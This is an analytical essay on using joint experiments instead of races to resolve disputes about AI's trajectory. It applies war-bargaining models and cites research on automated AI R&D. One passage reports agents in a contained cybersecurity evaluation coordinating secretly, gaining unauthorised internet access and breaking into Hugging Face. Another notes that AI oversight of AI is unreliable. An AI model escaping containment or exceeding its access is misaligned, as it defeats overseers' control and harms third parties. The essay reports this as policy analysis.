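# Joint experiments as an alternative to learning about AI by racing

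## What does it mean to learn about AI by racing, and what is the alternative?

Companies in the United States and China lead the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments see it as a source of strategic advantage. The two governments disagree about what to do with it, partly because they want different things and partly because nobody knows how it will develop. It is unclear, for instance, whether AI systems will soon do most AI research, and whether a lead of a few months would then give one state lasting superiority. These are trajectory questions, meaning factual questions about the future course of AI.

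The rivals answer such questions mainly by building the next system and seeing what happens. The alternative is a joint experiment, a test whose design, conduct and result are open to all the parties whose decisions depend on it. The parties might be two governments or several companies. They might share a laboratory or only attend the same evaluation, which is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The case for joint experiments draws on bargaining theory, in particular an account of why states fight wars that both would have done better to avoid.

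### Why rivals fail to settle

The standard version of that account comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). It starts from the fact that both sides lose resources by fighting. Whatever division of territory or influence a war ends in, both would have been better off agreeing to that division beforehand. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides did not reach such an agreement, and not only that each had something to gain.

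Formally, suppose that states A and B dispute something divisible, worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, but A loses a and B loses b from the fighting itself. A then expects p − a from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − b. Both states would be better off than at war with any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. This interval is called the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the combined losses from fighting. The result assumes that neither state has a taste for gambling and that the disputed thing can be divided. Fearon allows that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but he doubts that it often does, since states can usually add money to a settlement or link the dispute to another one.

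Applying this to an AI race requires some care, because a country pays to fight a war, whereas a company that sells each new model at a profit may gain from racing even if it never wins. Racers have a bargaining range only to the extent that the expense and danger of the race outweigh what it brings in.

Where the range does exist, Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still miss it. One is that states have private information, which their rivals lack, and an incentive to misrepresent it. His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan's chances were about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe an announcement that served Japan's interest. A convincing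 explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia to prevent it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies the same reasoning to bargaining between AI systems, and concludes that more capable systems may not escape the problem by default, because it arises from incentives and not from a lack of skill.

The other reason is a commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides know everything relevant. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely offer good terms today, but nothing stops it from demanding better ones once it is strong enough. In Fearon's analysis, its declining rival may prefer to fight now even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because it would later have to accept a worse peace. AI could make this problem acute. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a sudden acceleration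 in AI progress might let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could tempt its rivals to act pre-emptively.

The theory does not predict when bargaining will fail. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later article on it, treats Fearon's conditions as necessary but not sufficient for war, so that whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance.

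### What neither side knows

Private information is what one party knows and can hide from the others, such as how well a company's unreleased model performs. It differs from shared uncertainty, which is ignorance common to all the parties. For example, no company knows whether a lead in AI will prove decisive in 2030.

Much of the uncertainty about AI seems to be shared. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures in national security and found none who felt confident predicting how AI would change their field. The paper considers what could happen if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, which deter an attack because an enemy cannot easily find them. At that pace of research, an enemy might be able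 to find them before the last one first went to sea, but AI might also have no such effect. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that no state can be confident of gaining superiority from its investment, since technical capability rarely turns neatly into strategic advantage. The prospects for safety are no clearer. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and recent generations have become harder to oversee.

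On a strict definition of rationality, two parties with the same information should form the same estimate, so shared ignorance could not set them at odds. Fearon accepts that definition, but he grants that the world is complicated and that military analysts in different states may look at the same technology and reach different conclusions about it. He treats this as bounded rationality, which falls outside his main theory. It is a fair description of the dispute over AI, in which Pruet and colleagues found visions of the future that were often incompatible. Credible disclosure is enough to resolve such a dispute if one side knows the answer, but if no side knows it, somebody has to find out.

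Some bargains require an answer to a trajectory question, but finding the answer can prevent others. Torges suggests in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that AI developers have less to haggle over when they cannot foresee whom an arrangement will favour. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on deals struck before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, adds that two powers that each see an even chance of dominating the other may both prefer a guaranteed share, but that this deal is no longer possible once one of them has pulled ahead.

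### Learning by racing

Competitive revelation means learning how AI will develop from what rivals build and deploy against each other. A company trains a stronger model, uses it internally and then releases it. Its competitors see what the model can do, revise their plans and train stronger models of their own. One merit of learning this way is that actions are more credible than statements when everyone has a motive to bluff, as the theory of private information explains. Fearon notes that a rising state may even seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise. Similarly, a model performing a task in public is better evidence of its abilities than a press release.

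The most visible cost of racing is the spending. Chan and colleagues report that the leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a fraction of US economic output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. Companies would no doubt spend much of that money without any rivalry, because customers pay for the products, so only the extra spending caused by rivalry counts as a cost of racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to build superintelligence, holds that racing also misdirects resources, for instance by drawing them towards military systems and away from medical research.

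Racers also take risks while they learn. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that must choose between making a powerful technology safer and making it perform better, where a failure may bring disaster on all of them. In the model, a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Nobody knows whether AI is such a race. People who deploy AI to learn whether a safety method holds will also sometimes find out from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity evaluations, each supposedly isolated from the others. As Chan and colleagues recount, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had intended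 a contained test, and everyone else learned of the weakness in its containment because the containment failed.

A less obvious problem with racing is that the leader sees the answer first. Companies use new systems internally before they release them, and Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate much of its AI research with little sign of it outside. If it did so and progress sped up, that result would be the company's private information. Its rivals, like the Russians in 1904, would have to guess at a strength that the other side had reason to hide or exaggerate. If the speed-up also put the leader out of reach, there would be a commitment problem too. The parties can therefore end a race further from agreement than they were when none of them knew the answer.

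### What makes an experiment joint

An experiment has to meet four conditions to avoid that outcome.

Before the experiment, the parties must agree on the question and on which observations would count as which answer. This is difficult for AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that there is no common measure of research automation. It separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output that a given amount of computing power yields on the tasks already automated. Two delegations could observe the same laboratory and reach opposite conclusions if one looked at capability and the other at efficiency.

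They must also agree on which models take part, how much computing power the models get, how long the test runs and who scores it. If one party made these choices alone, it could make them suit its own case, and its rivals would suspect this even if it had chosen fairly.

All the parties must be able to observe the test while it runs. Otherwise, they would have to rely on a later report from someone with a motive to slant it.

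Lastly, spillover must stay limited. Spillover is the technical knowledge a participant gains beyond the agreed result, such as a rival's method for training a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time). A leader that expects to lose its lead by taking part will stay away. Limiting spillover conflicts with close observation, because the people who watch most closely also learn the most, so a workable design has to balance the two.

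Much of what governments and companies call cooperation on AI does not meet these conditions. In one-sided disclosure, for example, a party runs its own tests and chooses what to tell others. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange may well be useful, but it is only disclosure in both directions, because neither state watches the other's tests. Experts quoted in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government's broadcaster VOA, thought the two powers might set up a way to notify each other of incidents but did not expect them to discuss technological cooperation.

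A treaty inspector checks whether a party is keeping a promise, which that party already knows, whereas a joint experiment investigates a question nobody can answer yet. Spillover in joint experiments does resemble a problem with inspections, because both can expose secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control treaties fail largely because the openness needed to prove compliance also exposes military secrets.

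A joint experiment also differs from a joint project to build a product. Torges discusses rival developers building one AI system together, through anything from a shared engineering project to a full merger. They would then have to agree on whose goals the system serves, or who owns how much of it. The parties to an experiment need only a finding, and each can then continue with its own systems. The distinction is less clear for large shared facilities such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because the partners must build an expensive machine before they can learn anything from it.

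### Two states and one question

Suppose that states A and B disagree about whether automated AI research would accelerate itself. A believes it would, because AI systems would do the work of a vast number of researchers and produce better AI systems, which would do still more research. B believes the process would soon run short of computing power, because testing new ideas uses a great deal of it. Chan and colleagues judge that the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if the experiments needed to find advances require proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. They also say that nobody yet knows whether the experiments do require it.

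A and B may both be sincere, but their disagreement undermines their bargaining. A thinks that even a short lead could become permanent, so it wants strict limits on automated research and rejects any that B might evade. B disagrees and suspects that the limits are meant to stop it from catching up.

If two states race to automate AI research, the first to succeed will learn within some months whether progress is speeding up, and it will decide what to tell the other. In a joint experiment, the two states first agree on what would count as acceleration. They then set AI systems to do research with different amounts of computing power, and scientists from both states watch how quickly the results improve, without either state obtaining the other's training methods. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in 2025, proposes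 similar tests, including randomised computing budgets and studies at different scales.

If the experiments clearly showed that research stalls without more computing power, A would have less reason to insist on limits. If they showed that research accelerates anyway, B would see that A's alarm was justified, but both states would also see how much they could gain by secretly breaking an agreement.

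## When does shared knowledge help rivals reach agreement?

Resolving a factual dispute helps two rivals settle only if the dispute was preventing agreement. Some facts make agreement harder once both sides know them. A small numerical example helps distinguish these cases.

### A prize of 100

Two states, X and Y, are racing for an advantage in AI worth 100 in total. X is ahead, and racing costs each state 10. If takeoff is fast, meaning here that automated AI research speeds itself up and turns small leads into large ones, X has a 90% chance of winning the whole prize. If takeoff is slow, each state has an even chance. Both states know all this, and both care only about their average winnings. They disagree only about the probability of a fast takeoff, which X puts at 0.8 and Y puts at 0.2.

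X therefore expects to win with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Racing is worth 82 − 10 = 72 to X, so X will reject any settlement that gives it less. Y thinks X will win with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, so Y puts its own chance at 42% and values racing at 42 − 10 = 32. The two minimum demands add up to 104, but there is only 100 to divide, so no deal is possible even though the two states will lose a combined 20 by racing.

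More generally, if X puts the probability of a fast takeoff at pX and Y puts it at pY, X demands 40 + 40pX and Y demands 40 − 40pY. The sum is 80 + 40(pX − pY), which exceeds 100 only if pX is more than 0.5 above pY. Disagreement about the probability makes a deal harder only when both sides are optimistic about their own chances. If X doubted a fast takeoff and Y expected one, both would be pessimistic about their own chances, and a deal would be easier than if they agreed on the probability.

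| Beliefs about a fast takeoff | X demands | Y demands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X says 0.8, Y says 0.2 | 72 | 32 | 104 |
| Both say 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Both are certain of it | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Both have ruled it out | 40 | 40 | 80 |

When both states put the probability of a fast takeoff at 0.5, neither has any idea whether it will happen, yet they have a bargaining range 20 wide. Each state's belief in the forecast that favours it is what blocks a deal here, not shared ignorance.

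Governments setting economic policy may disagree about how the economy works. In *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2009) give the example of one government that believes a Keynesian model and another that believes a monetary one. They cite an argument by Frankel and Rockett that such governments can do worse by coordinating their policies than by acting alone.

Ignorance can still impede ambitious agreements when states must make costly policy changes without knowing how much these would weaken them if cooperation later failed. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, identifies this uncertainty as an obstacle to deep cooperation. X would face this uncertainty if it had to dismantle a research programme without knowing how quickly it could rebuild it.

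### What a test would change

Suppose X and Y jointly run a test that settles whether takeoff will be fast or slow. If the test shows a fast takeoff, X demands 80 and Y demands nothing. If it shows a slow one, each demands 40. The demands total 80 either way, so a deal is possible.

Both states also expect to gain from holding the test. Suppose they split equally the 20 that they save by not racing. X then gets 90 after a fast result and 50 after a slow one, so it expects 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 on average, compared with 72 from racing. Y expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 42, compared with 32. Each would take part even if its share of the test's cost were almost 10. The optimism that prevented a settlement makes both states want the test, because each is fairly sure that the result will prove it right.

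One of them will be disappointed. After a slow result, X receives only 50, less than the 72 it used to expect from racing. It should still accept, because it now knows racing would bring it 40.

No real test of AI's future would be conclusive. Suppose a test gives the right answer 70% of the time, whichever answer is right, and both states accept this figure. By Bayes' rule, a fast result moves X from 0.8 to 0.90 and Y from 0.2 to 0.37. The gap between them is still 0.53, so their demands total slightly more than 101 and there is no deal. If the test is right 75% of the time, the estimates move to 0.92 and 0.43, the gap falls just below 0.5, and a deal becomes possible. The threshold is about 74.4%, whether the result is fast or slow.

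Repeating a weak test can make up for its weakness. If two independent tests, each right 70% of the time, give the same answer, the gap shrinks to 0.38 and a deal exists. But two such tests contradict each other 42% of the time, which leaves the gap between X and Y unchanged. Two runs that share a design flaw would not be independent, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

X and Y may fail to reach a deal even when one exists, because they still have to divide the 20 they save. Fearon argues in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* that states bargain harder over agreements they expect to last, and may delay in the hope of better terms. An agreement on AI could lock in the balance of power for a long time, which gives both states a reason to hold out.

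### Settling before anyone knows

Sometimes the parties would do better without the test. Suppose the two states in the earlier case, which both put the probability of a fast takeoff at 0.5, could settle today by giving X 70 and Y 30. If they ran a conclusive test first and then split the savings equally, they would end up at either 90 and 10 or 50 and 50. The averages would still be 70 and 30, but each state would face a gamble.

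A risk-averse state would rather avoid the gamble. Suppose each state values its share logarithmically, so that doubling the share is always worth the same. An even gamble between 10 and 50 is then worth as much to Y as a guaranteed share of about 22, and one between 90 and 50 is worth as much to X as a guaranteed share of about 67. Both would prefer to sign the 70–30 deal and leave the question unanswered.

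Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect. Something similar would happen to fire insurance if everyone knew in advance which houses would burn. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined an economy with one good, corn. Each person will have 200 units in one possible future and 80 in another. If only one person learns which future is coming, that person can profit by trading claims on corn. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust immediately and each person ends up with the corn they would have had anyway. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for such knowledge.

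He reached a different answer for the case where people can also invest. In his example, each person can give up one unit of corn today for 25 extra units in the good future or 24 in the bad one, but must choose which future to invest for. Public knowledge of which future is coming lets everyone make the right investment. A joint experiment is likewise more useful when its result changes what the parties do, for instance by showing which safeguards are worth adopting, than when it only changes how they divide a prize.

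Torges's point that AI developers have less to haggle over when they cannot foresee whom a deal will favour also appears in research on treaties, where it is called the "veil of uncertainty". In Finus and Pintassilgo's model of climate treaties, countries first decide whether to join and then choose how far to cut emissions. Members act in their joint interest, and outsiders benefit from the cuts without contributing their share. When countries are uncertain only about who gains most, and they learn this before deciding whether to join, only small groups of members hold together. Cooperation is more effective when they decide without knowing.

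The economist Charles Kolstad infers that the prospect of learning should lead countries to agree earlier, because they may end up with a worse agreement if they wait. For a single decision-maker, by contrast, the prospect of learning can be a reason to wait.

But the evidence for the veil is mixed. Finus and Pintassilgo think learning does harm only under exceptional conditions. They also describe research on trade reform by Fernandez and Rodrik that reached the opposite conclusion. It found that people who can't tell who will win and who will lose tend to keep the status quo, even when the reform would bring an overall gain.

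More importantly for X and Y, the climate model assumes that all countries hold the same expectations. The argument for ignorance is strongest when the parties already agree about the odds and could settle without a test. X and Y hold beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, so they have no such settlement that a test could prevent.

The parties can also protect themselves before they learn the answer. Finus and Pintassilgo find that suitable payments between countries can reduce the harm from learning and may turn it into a benefit. In the example with a common belief of 0.5, X and Y could agree in advance to divide the prize 80–20 after a fast result and 60–40 after a slow one. Neither would do better by racing after learning the result, and each side's share would vary half as much as under an equal split of the savings.

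### When a little evidence raises the risk

Noisy results can also rule out a deal that was possible before the test. Suppose that X starts at 0.5 and Y at 0.05. Their demands add up to 98, so they could settle. They then run a test that is right 75% of the time, and it points to a fast takeoff. X moves to 0.75. Y moves only to 0.14, because it was so confident of a slow takeoff that it attributes the result mainly to error. Their demands now total more than 104, so they can no longer settle.

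*Learning to Fight* (Fey, 2015) shows that noisy evidence can raise the risk of war even when it makes a state less uncertain. In the model, country 1 would win a war with probability p. Country 2 knows p, but country 1 does not and initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Country 1 may first observe a signal, such as the outcome of a skirmish or of a war between other countries, which is good news for country 1 with probability p. It then demands a share of the prize, and country 2 either accepts or fights.

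If war costs each country a tenth of the prize, then without a signal country 1 demands 90% of the prize and the risk of war is 80%. After bad news it demands only 70%, but the risk rises to 84% because its opponent is now more likely to be strong. Country 1 could reduce the risk by demanding even less, but it prefers to gamble because the costs of war are low. Fey finds that bad news raises the risk of war whenever the two countries' combined costs are below a quarter of the prize.

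Earlier work had suggested that less uncertainty means less war. Fey attributes the difference in results to that work's assumption that a country's uncertainty falls while its average estimate stays the same. Real evidence usually changes the estimate too, and therefore what the country demands.

The problem can persist even with several signals. With five signals and combined costs of war below about 12% of the prize, the chance of a sequence that raises the risk is at least one in six. Fey shows that for any finite number of signals, such a sequence is likely at some costs of war, though these costs may be tiny. The risk falls to zero as the number of signals grows without limit.

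This is weaker evidence against joint tests than it appears. Fey compares the risk after particular signals with the risk without a signal. In the example above, good news lowers the risk to about 67%. Good and bad news are equally likely, so the average risk with a signal is about 76%, lower than the 80% without one. A government deciding whether to look at the evidence should therefore still look. The model also concerns private information, since country 2 knows the answer from the beginning, whereas neither X nor Y knows how fast takeoff will be.

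Studies of real wars have produced mixed evidence. Fey cites Ramsay's analysis of battles, which found little support for the idea that battles end wars by revealing information, and a later study by Kaplow and Gartzke, which found preliminary support for the view that less uncertainty means less conflict. X and Y could lower the risk from a misleading early result by agreeing to complete a fixed series of tests before they bargain over any of them.

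### Results that predict a shift of power

Even an accurate result can prevent a settlement if it shows that one side will soon be much stronger, because this creates Fearon's commitment problem.

Suppose that Y could sabotage X's AI programme before takeoff, which would leave each state with 25. Before the test, Y expects to get 32 from racing, so it has no reason to sabotage X. If the test shows conclusively that takeoff will be fast, racing becomes worthless to Y, and sabotage becomes its best alternative to a deal. Both states would still do better if X took 70 and gave Y 30. But X would have to keep giving Y its share after X's lead had become overwhelming, when Y could no longer force it to. If Y does not trust X to do this, it may choose sabotage, which it would not have considered without the test.

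The predicted date of a shift in power may matter as much as the shift itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state watches a rival trying to acquire new weapons. In the model, the estimated time until the rival succeeds predicts preventive war better than the existence of its programme does. A joint experiment that predicted the date of a fast takeoff would supply such an estimate. X could reduce the danger of war by transferring Y's share early, in a form that X could not easily take back.

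Companies may keep promises they made before anyone knew who was ahead. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, model companies that pledge to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The pledge makes winning less valuable, so companies have less reason to neglect safety. In the model, an early pledge can in theory guarantee full safety and leave every company better off on average, and companies that later learn one another's capabilities rarely want to withdraw.

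However, withdrawing during the race is different from refusing to pay after winning it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, which is what Y would fear from X.

### Racing with better information

X and Y may also learn the answer and never bargain. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) find in *Racing to the Precipice* that when rivals can only adjust how they race, more information can make a disaster more likely.

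In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

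In a race between two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, there is no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, because both choose full safety. The risk is about 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% if both capabilities are public.

A team that doesn't know how capable it is gains little by cutting safety, because the cut is unlikely to decide who wins and makes any victory more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader's level of safety then equals its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader only slightly ahead of its rival takes almost no precautions.

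If n teams compete without knowing any capabilities, the risk is 1 − μ/(en) when μ is less than en, and zero otherwise. This risk rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. If capabilities are public, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is less than e.

Teams can be safer when everyone's capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 50% when nobody knows any capabilities, about 78% when each team knows only its own, and about 67% when both are public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams should share more when enmity is low and capability matters little, and keep their knowledge private when either is high.

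These results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax that assumption in a model of two states, where capabilities and safety choices otherwise work in much the same way. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 each state has an equal chance of winning, and as m grows the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

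A race in which no state knows any state's capabilities, including its own, is again at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own. The effect of making capabilities public depends on m, which sets how much a lead in score improves a state's chance of winning. In simulations with high enmity, public information was safer than private information when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when m was higher. At m = 6, a state has about a 65% chance of winning if its lead equals a tenth of the score it would give up to be fully safe.

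Disclosure has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut safety to win. In a less decisive race, cutting safety does little to improve a state's chances, so even close rivals remain fairly careful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States quickly built up its own force. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that race.

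The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, had the opposite effect. It revealed how far the Soviet programme had come, and the United States, which had not treated speed as a priority, launched a satellite four months later. Such cases illustrate how the model might apply, but they do not test it because, according to the paper, decisiveness is hard to measure.

Neither model allows the rivals to make a deal, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information could play a different role if agreements were possible. Their results describe what might happen if X and Y ran a joint experiment and then failed to reach a deal.

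The models also concern knowledge of who is ahead, which X and Y already have. Their uncertainty about takeoff speed is closer to uncertainty about m, because a fast takeoff would make a small lead more decisive. A shared finding that takeoff will be slow could therefore make the race safer even without a deal, while a finding that takeoff will be fast could make the race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states know m, but they suggest studying states that do not. A state might cut safety only because it wrongly thinks its rival considers the race decisive, and a shared result could correct that belief.

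### Learning about danger instead of strength

How dangerous a technology is and who is ahead in developing it are separate questions. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, he urged the US government to allow time for more calculations, and the team showed that the disaster was improbable. The answer was the same for every country, so learning it would not have strengthened one side's claim against another's.

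In the example, let c be each state's cost of racing, which can include the risk of an accident as well as the money spent. The two demands then add up to 100 − 2c + 40(pX − pY). With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, a deal is possible once c reaches 12. Joint safety tests that persuaded both states to raise their estimate of c from 10 to 12 would therefore make a deal possible, even if X and Y never agreed about takeoff. Bova and colleagues similarly conclude that the bargaining range widens as the shared danger grows. Reassuring results would narrow the range, but an agreement would then have less harm to prevent.

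Rivals can disagree about danger too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their computing power between safety and performance, and who may hold different beliefs about how much safety a given amount of computing power provides. Those who think safety takes little computing power see less need to invest in it. The paper does not model a joint test, but its assumptions suggest why it would matter for all the developers to see the result. If only one of them learned that safety takes a lot of computing power, it would probably move some away from performance, and then lose more often to competitors who still thought safety takes little.

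## Which questions about AI's course could a joint experiment answer?

A joint experiment helps rivals only if it can answer the question that divides them, and some questions about AI's course are much easier to test than others. Researchers can test some with only small models and modest computing power, while others require a frontier model. Still others concern what happens once millions of people and organisations use AI, which no laboratory can reproduce.

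### From small models to the whole economy

Experiments on small models could measure how much progress in AI software comes from better training data and how much from better algorithms. Existing estimates rely on statistics from published research, in which nobody controlled the data or the algorithms. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes controlled tests instead. A laboratory could train hundreds of small models, changing one factor at a time. If most of the progress came from data, a software-driven intelligence explosion would look less likely.

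METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has already run an experiment on this scale, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors had needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or some $2,500 at $150 an hour, though it stressed that this figure was very uncertain. It then let six AI models independently spend up to $10,000 improving a version that people had already heavily optimised. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%, but the AI models made only small contributions.

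A method that works in small training runs may fail in large ones, and checking this takes as much compute as a frontier training run. Few organisations have that much, and most of them are the rivals. The rivals are also best placed to test whether the newest models speed up AI research. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, notes that AI systems reproduced about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later. But Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

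Whether AI will transform the economy or give one state lasting military superiority depends on wide deployment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. A forecast of those answers based on the rapid rise in benchmark scores would have been badly wrong. The outcome also depends on people who have no part in any experiment. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

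Governments could give AI tools to randomly chosen firms to learn how a firm fares when many of its competitors lack the tools. They would not learn what happens when everyone has them, because there is no other world economy to serve as a control group.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

Rivals can find out whether an experiment's result would matter to them before they fund it. Scientists who disagree sometimes design a decisive test together, which Mellers, Yuan and colleagues call adversarial collaboration in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. In an inexpensive version that needs no laboratory, experts from opposing camps state in advance which future observations would change their estimates, and by how much.

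*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such an exercise, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 participants in April and May 2023. The concerned participants, all experts on AI or related risks, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly people with strong records in general forecasting, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates most. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants' forecasts implied that the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

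The project followed a larger tournament that had been similarly disappointing. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and generalists in that tournament argued for four months without materially changing each other's views. The two camps in the smaller project were closer on a broader question. When asked how likely AI was to cause severe harm over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned participants 40%.

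A 5% reduction would be too little for X and Y, the two states in the earlier example. Their estimates of the probability of a fast takeoff were 0.6 apart, and they had to close about a sixth of that gap before they could settle. However, their task is easier than that of the forecasters, who used evidence from before 2030 to predict events up to 2100. A dispute about whether AI research will accelerate in the next few years is much closer to what a test could measure.

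Even so, more data might not settle the question. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or a plateau. The two groups also made different assumptions about how AI research works, so they could interpret the same evidence differently. If researchers used AI heavily, one group might see the start of a feedback loop, while the other might see the adoption of a new tool like the spreadsheet. Asking both groups for their predictions before an experiment would at least show if the results would change neither group's views.

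### Does AI research accelerate itself?

Of the two states introduced at the start, A expects AI systems to produce better AI systems at an increasing pace, and B expects the process to run short of compute.

Cunningham and colleagues make A's claim more precise. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems keep speeding up progress while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Full automation does not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI systems' ability to find them.

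Their central measure is algorithmic efficiency. If it doubles, developers can train a model of a given capability with half the compute. In simplified notation, the acceleration sustains itself when

r × u × s > 1.

Here r, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The term u is the proportional rise in research effort when AI models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The term s measures how strongly algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate s at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

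Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is 1. The acceleration then sustains itself only if u exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive over a period in which it gained roughly 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a true fourfold gain would be only 9% per point.

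This favours B for now, but the conclusion could change. One of the newer estimates they cite puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, r would rise to about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two members of the team call the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

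B could point out that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If progress requires ever more experiments, adding researchers without adding compute achieves little. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that under one standard assumption, holding compute fixed cuts the return to research to about a third of what it would otherwise be. But even if B is right that compute sets a limit, that limit could be high enough to give A reason to worry. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula in which labour can only partly replace compute. At one setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. Forethought also quotes Epoch's admission that it knows of no good estimate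 for this setting.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most detailed evidence published from inside a company. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index rates research tasks from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (level AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

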